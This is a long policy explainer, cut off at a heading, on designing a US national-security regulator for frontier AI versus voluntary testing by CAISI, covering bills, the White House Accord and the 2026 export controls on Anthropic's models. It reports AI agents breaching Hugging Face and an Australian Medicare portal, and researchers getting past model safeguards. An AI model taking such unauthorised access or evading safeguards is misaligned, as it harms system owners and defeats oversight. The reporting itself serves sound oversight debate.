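# A narrow national-security regulator for frontier AI: whether it should replace voluntary standards bodies, and how it would be designed

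## What a narrow regulator for frontier AI would be, and what it would replace

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in the United States each company decides for itself when a new model is ready for release. Government testers can examine a model before release only if the developer lets them. During 2026, members of Congress, policy groups and several of the developers called for firmer oversight. One proposal is a small, expert federal agency that would focus on a few grave dangers and have legal power over the few firms whose models might cause them. No such agency exists. Congress has several bills before it, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which ideas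 should become law.

Google's release of its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026 illustrates the present arrangement. Argon is very good at finding and fixing critical flaws in software, and it could find the same flaws for an attacker. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google released Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts rather than the public, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Within weeks it also limited access to a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports Google's own scores for Carbon with the guardrails off, which were 88.2% on a test of identifying vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them.

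Google judged the risk, perhaps well, and picked the first users. A less patient rival with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone, and no federal AI statute would have required a delay. When the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026, it had to rely on export-control authority.

A voluntary standards body writes guidance or tests models with developers' consent, and cannot compel or forbid anything. The main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. A binding regulator is a public agency with statutory power to demand information, set requirements, and penalise or stop firms that breach them. Either can carry out pre-release review, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. Licensing goes further by making release unlawful until the regulator approves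 it. A covered model is one that meets a law's or framework's test for being subject to review.

### A ladder of powers

An agency's power over a developer can run from almost nothing to a full veto:

1. Guidance. The agency publishes advice on testing and securing models, and developers follow it or don't.
2. Voluntary testing. A developer may let the agency examine a model before release.
3. Mandatory disclosure. The developer must publish its safety plans and report serious incidents.
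4. Mandatory testing without a veto. The developer must submit the model, but can release it whatever the testers find.
5. Power to order corrections. The agency can require changes and hold the model back until the developer makes them.
6. Licensing. Nobody may release the model until the agency says yes.

Official federal policy is still mostly voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on measures such as voluntary internal and external safety audits. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which implies that it isn't legally binding. Voluntary testing is based on a June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and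 Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. One clause says the order must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

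Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines voluntary testing, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for taking part. Putting testing into statute would not necessarily make it compulsory. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would write "voluntary agreements" with developers into law.

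Several states have already mandated disclosure. California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the new requirements. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Disclosure exposes a poor safety plan but doesn't necessarily force anyone to improve it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's practices to adequately address the risks.

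OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes a step further, proposing that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the strength of this requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. An understaffed office would miss deadlines, and the requirement would lapse for each model whose deadline it missed. The proposal is weaker than OpenAI's position in 2023, when it openly advocated licensing, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

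The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, is stronger. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would review covered models, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strongest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing regime.

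Much of the practical difference between these upper rungs is in what happens when the government does nothing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the government should be able to block a model that testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous. If the government has only a blocking power, a developer can release a model unless the government acts, whereas a licence requires approval first. A rule of deemed approval, which lets a product go ahead if the authority misses its deadline, makes a licence work much like a blocking power. A bill's default is therefore more informative than whether the bill calls the power a licence.

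Some powers don't fit on the ladder because they apply at a moment other than release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with no review beforehand. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside such testing. The bill as worded would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it, and a release gate would also miss incidents that occur during testing before release.

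One remedy is to start earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs and later must show that a run is acceptably safe before it starts. Amodei's newer outline, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), also includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

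### Three senses of "narrow"

A regulator can be narrow in the developers it covers, the risks it considers or the powers it holds. Anthropic's draft bill is narrow in all three. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the framework behind the bill applies only to the largest developers. The government could stop a model only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop it.

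The three don't have to go together. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act is aimed only at frontier developers, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, calls the act's emergency authority "targeted". But Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A regulator with that power over five firms is narrow only in the number of firms it covers.

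The risks usually listed are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Some proposals narrow or expand this list. The June executive order concerns only hacking ability, while Amodei adds AI research done by AI, because it could accelerate the other dangers.

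A general AI regulator would also deal with many other problems, such as biased hiring software, misuse of personal data, lost jobs and products that cheat or injure consumers. Those are closer to the concerns in the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March, which AP summarises as child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. ARI would leave most matters outside national security to the states, and OpenAI would leave several to them, including youth protection. One practical argument for this division is that people who can tell whether a model would help build a pathogen can rarely audit a hiring tool. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that the public will have little trust in a body that tests for the worries of companies and security agencies but ignores the public's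 own, such as jobs and privacy. They want protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights.

### The case for and the case against

The first argument for such an agency is about incentives. A developer that spends an extra two months on safety pays for the delay alone and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Schiff rejects self-policing because of this collective action problem. If the model later helps someone disable a hospital, most of the loss falls on people who never bought it and had no say in its release. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways past them, in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them. The second argument is about secrecy. A company cannot fully check its model against what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers or weapons design, and OpenAI itself lists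 classified intelligence among the things no private company can replicate. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, adds that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to stand in for government. This second argument supports government testing more directly than it supports a government veto.

One objection to giving an agency a veto is that it would have to rely on weak tests. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour an oversight body, write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models score so high on benchmarks that the tests no longer tell them apart, uncertainty in the results goes unreported, and a certificate becomes outdated as the system changes. The agency might also be slow. Amodei, though he wants binding rules, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he says a drug candidate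 typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system. Google got from Argon to Carbon in weeks. An agency that can hold back a product could also use that power to punish a company or favour its competitor. The James Madison Institute, objecting in May to an early White House plan for pre-release review, warned that government chokepoints expand if left unchecked. Five Democratic senators raised a related concern in August, when they called the administration's handling of new models "ad hoc and unpredictable", but they drew the opposite conclusion. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they want a statute because officials are already restricting models without published rules.

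### What "replace" could mean

Congress could abolish the voluntary arrangements by closing CAISI, ending its testing agreements and giving the work to a new agency. It could instead give CAISI legal powers and make it the regulator. OpenAI's plan goes part of the way, with a permanent CAISI and compulsory testing but no veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger "CAISI+" inside the Commerce Department. That expansion would need more money, since Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the office's funding this year at about $15 million. Or Congress could create a regulator above the existing bodies, which would continue to write test methods and examine models while the regulator issued orders.

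Whether the same office should both test and enforce matters partly because it could affect how open developers are. A developer that shows an embarrassing result to a voluntary tester today might be slower to show it to an office that can fine it. Keeping the tester and the enforcer separate could protect that openness, though a regulator with a legal right to the records would depend on it less.

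### Eight cases and six questions

Evidence on the choice between a regulator and voluntary standards bodies comes from eight cases. Two are regimes already operating for AI: CAISI's testing by agreement, and the administration's combination of an export order and an unpublished review framework. Three are established regulators of other dangerous technologies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the same three as models for what it calls approval regulation, in which the government must clear a product for development, production and marketing. Amodei also takes the FAA as his model. Unlike any AI proposal, these three agencies have long records, which include bad decisions.

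The other three are kinds of proposal from 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he likened it to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The American AI Security Act would give the job to the NSA. The third kind, which includes the FRONTIER Act in the House and plans from ARI and Anthropic, would rely on civilian officials.

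They differ in what triggers review, who bears the burden of proof, what deadlines apply, and who benefits when a deadline passes. The trigger can be the amount of computing that went into a model, as in the FRONTIER Act, or a measured ability, as in the June executive order. An applicant for a licence has to show that its product is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order against a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Timing can also affect when a regulator starts work, since most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

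The current bills differ on who would do the testing. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations. The consequences of failure range from a published finding to a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day. As checks on the regulator, that bill would give developers an expedited hearing and an appeal to the federal courts, and would give Congress a copy of every order. By contrast, under the arrangements of summer 2026, five senators had to write to the administration to ask what its policy was.

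## Voluntary testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the new office and to follow his administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

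The Trump administration kept the office but renamed it. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the office would become a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" center. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised, in remarks that CIO Dive quoted, that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said the new center would test for "demonstrable risks". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) gives as examples cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign influence spread through adversaries' AI systems. The office's daily work seems to have changed less than the way officials describe it. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer that it still tests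 frontier models and does research much as it did under Biden.

The testing depends on agreements with individual companies. The institute announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

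This autumn the office got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most bills and proposals about the office predate the change and use the name CAISI.

### What happens in a test

The developer decides whether to offer a model for testing and in what form. A version without safeguards is valuable because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model could have answered. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards, gets whatever dangerous knowledge the model has. With both versions, testers can measure how dangerous the underlying model is and, separately, how well the safeguards hold.

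One recent benchmark for this testing is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the center. Existing chemistry tests mostly ask for plainly harmful things. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis. The researchers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what the person already knows. They keep the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without being any better at chemistry.

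Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best got roughly 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible dangerous use. Scale's research lead had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are useful, but a score of 67% doesn't measure how much closer a malicious beginner would get to a working weapon, so someone still has to judge that.

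After the tests, CAISI gives the developer feedback. The developer can fix all or some of the problems, or release the model unchanged. It can also decline to submit its next model. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that developers "can walk away at any time" and argues that Americans would not accept this from makers of other potentially dangerous products. Neither developers nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

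### The British comparison

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same kind of work and also lacks direct regulatory powers. It gives some idea of what a voluntary tester can do with more money and better political connections.

CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart, AISI. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for reliable, systematic testing. Transformer reports that this consists of $10 million from Congress and this year's half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the British budget at about eight times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of around $80–90 million.

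AISI's and CAISI's results also differ. When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered but none that CAISI discovered.

This is suggestive, but it isn't a fair count of what each institute found, because developers write the cards and choose what goes into them. A finding that drew on classified weapons information might never appear. Timing could also explain some of the gap, since CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company had to take it offline in June, possibly too late for the card. Still, an office with less than a third of its counterpart's staff would probably find less, even if its people were equally good.

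AISI's record is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. American companies gave a foreign government's testers access to their models, the testers found real weaknesses, and the companies publicly acknowledged this. AISI has no legal veto, but it has other kinds of influence. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer doubts that the United States could simply copy this, partly because the two governments work so differently. The list of vulnerabilities also doesn't show whether AISI has ever persuaded a company to postpone a release.

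CAISI has some of the same strengths on a smaller scale. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants a much bigger office, says the present one produces consistently rigorous evaluations and has credibility in both industry and government. Developers show considerable trust when they give access to models without safeguards.

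Voluntary testing can also adapt quickly. CAISI added three developers in May without waiting for Congress. If a new model makes an old test useless, CAISI's staff can write another. A regulator revising binding requirements would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. It would have to give notice, take public comments and justify each change, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. Those steps take time, but they let outsiders see who is influencing the rules.

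### How the administration sidelined the office

Most of CAISI's problems in 2026 had little to do with the quality of its testing. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says people attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and announced the May agreements. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website describing those agreements without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

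CAISI also played only a minor part in the government's biggest decisions about frontier models, which were to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June and to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the capabilities of Anthropic's model, and CAISI seems to have tested it, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the outcome.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury findings that displease the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and possibly more money. The public is less able to check whether findings have been altered, because the administration stopped publishing the reports that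 would show it.

Legal power over developers would not have prevented most of this. Burns lost the job because the White House could remove the director, and the reports stopped because the administration could stop them. A licensing agency whose head the president could fire at will could be treated the same way, with more at stake. A statute could require publication and protect the director whether or not the office had any power over companies. CAISI's peripheral role in the June decisions is different, because CAISI had no authority there and the officials who did had much less technical expertise.

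### Self-policing and the White House Accord

While CAISI was losing influence, the administration asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On September 29, 2026 six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not reach.
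2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

This structure is sensible, and public companies use much the same one for their financial accounts. But securities law requires those companies to be audited, and a public board inspects the auditors. The Accord has nothing equivalent and says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down.

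None of the four layers involves a government tester. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit working on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. The administration hasn't given a clear answer or said how it will monitor compliance with the Accord. The companies can limit what an outside evaluator sees or drop the evaluator.

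Days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Associated Press that by appointing Clayton and the Pentagon official, the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. Toh thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

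The Force has at least set dates for the Accord. After a meeting with the signatories on December 3, the White House said that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also slightly odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has set the standards it will be audited against.

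### A test of voluntary disclosure

When a company decides for itself whom to tell about an incident and when, a government may not find out for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

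Voluntary disclosure did eventually work, but the government went about three months without knowing that someone else's software had been inside a health system, which is a long time. If the agent had taken sensitive records, officials would have lost months in which they could have warned patients and fixed the vulnerability. The delay would have been just as long whatever the agent had done, so as far as disclosure is concerned, it was luck that little harm resulted.

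CAISI might not have caught the problem beforehand. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so an agent could pass after doing something terrible along the way. Even a well-funded tester would therefore need prompt incident reports, which could reveal behaviour its tests missed.

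In October the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in the summary of Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is firmer than the Accord, but Trump created the Force without a new statute from Congress to back such threats.

A reporting law would help only if its terms were precise. OpenAI has proposed that developers report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a working rule would also need a threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and some confidentiality. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report is still not settled. An intrusion with minor effects might fall below the reporting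 threshold. A duty to inform an American agency also wouldn't necessarily mean that the Australian government was told.

### Strengthening CAISI instead of replacing it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has good staff and working agreements but very little money or protection. There are several plans to fix that, and the record so far doesn't show that the United States needs a different tester.

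The smallest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June. It would establish CAISI in law, so that an administration could not easily abolish it, and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more funding, but a procedural rule held them to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the office could then continue its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill also orders a study of whether to give CAISI more powers and whether to move it out of NIST. The study responds to a concern that the Commerce Department's main mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing. Some members have discussed moving the office to the Energy, State or War Department.

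The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go much further and authorize $100 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists CAISI first in its contents, before the parts on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. CAISI would leave NIST but remain in the Commerce Department, where it would license the private organisations that audit developers. Each frontier company would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also preempt state AI laws, more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Transformer judged that this left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

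The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a "CAISI+" gives the most detailed cost estimate. Using figures from mid-2025, it estimates that the office would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Part of the setup cost is for secure computing. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the government has to keep a copy. Anyone who stole it would have the model without the developer's safeguards. The computing cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its large models, but it would have to withstand hackers working for foreign governments.

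The CAISI+ memo would also address the sidelining by making the office's director, by law, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the power to convene emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. In June 2026, this would have guaranteed CAISI a hearing, though not necessarily a decisive one. The memo is more cautious about power over companies, proposing that the White House study whether the office needs a right of access to models, or an incident-reporting system backed by subpoenas like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The work had to begin at once for the office to reach full capacity by early 2027. CAISI's present budget is less than a quarter of the low estimate for running the larger office.

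OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would make testing compulsory without giving CAISI the power to block a release. It also asks for the office to have faster hiring, access to classified computers and a director who reports to a cabinet secretary. CAISI would certify private assessors to examine developers periodically, including the models that companies use only internally. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would be a particular priority. The plan's one firm sanction would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate only if they wanted government customers.

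The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line and concluded that its "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. If a developer released a model against CAISI's advice and it caused severe harm, the developer might be liable. That may be enough for ordinary risks, but it is a much weaker safeguard against a biological attack or a loss of control, because a lawsuit can't undo the damage. The institute sees real value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers, but considers the lack of power to block a release a serious safety drawback.

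It also objects to letting a developer go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline, and suggests a limited extension instead. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the developer would still know the maximum wait and the government would have more time to finish.

More funding alone wouldn't settle who decides what counts as dangerous. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods together with developers, using measurements that developers supply. The institute warns that even a neutral law would in effect put industry in charge if it relied on benchmarks that industry had shaped. It would prefer that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. It also questions the plan for a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers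 and government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

Another danger is that Congress could free developers from California's rules before the federal ones work. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Congress can preempt a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and hire people.

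Sexton would keep CAISI, give it at least $100 million a year and, unlike OpenAI, let it block the sale of models that fail review. CAISI could make that decision itself, or Congress could leave it to licensed private auditors. Using CAISI would be simpler and would make it easier to draw on classified information, but Sexton acknowledges that it would also risk delay and political misuse by the White House.

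## The 2026 export order against Anthropic and the unpublished review framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave access only to a handful of organisations for defensive work. The White House had spent a year promising developers broad freedom, but it now began drafting an executive order on frontier models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the signing slipped by about two weeks amid industry worries about overregulation. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 gave the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline.

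Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the text the White House published, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model would count as covered, and could help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early. The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

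The disclaimer in section 3(c) means only that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Washington Technology described it as an explicit prohibition, but a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on such a power ten days after the signing.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually still not reach anything dangerous. Before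 the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

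Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the weakness could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico, in remarks quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

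Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, and all of them could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

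Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several outsiders took a similar view. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The government offered no official explanation at first. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that a bipartisan group of House members wrote on June 18 to demand one and to ask whether rival companies should expect the same treatment.

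Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On June 30 he removed the remaining controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had been to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, an explanation from which another developer could learn very little about what it would have to do.

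### How an export control reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may export and when they need a licence. Changing those rules for everyone usually takes time, but BIS can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, often before it publishes a broader rule. The Anthropic letter used the same instrument but covered every foreign person in the world.

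An export can take place entirely within the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents but covers people on ordinary work visas, including many AI researchers.

The difficulty with a hosted model is working out what the company has exported. Fable's weights never leave the servers that run it. A customer types a request, the request travels to a data centre, and an answer comes back. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control:

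- The weights. These are the easiest to call technology, but a control on them would affect employees who handle them and leave ordinary customers alone.
- Dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
- Any use of the running model. This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest basis in earlier practice.

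Because the restriction was based on nationality, Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. A Canadian living in Ohio on a work visa would still have had access. The letter took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check citizenship in real time, so Anthropic blocked Americans too.

The shutdown also cut off people who were helping to make the models safer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. Rozenshtein warned that restricting Anthropic's foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguard. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they were a poor fit for a weakness that an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a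 foreign one.

### The legal dispute

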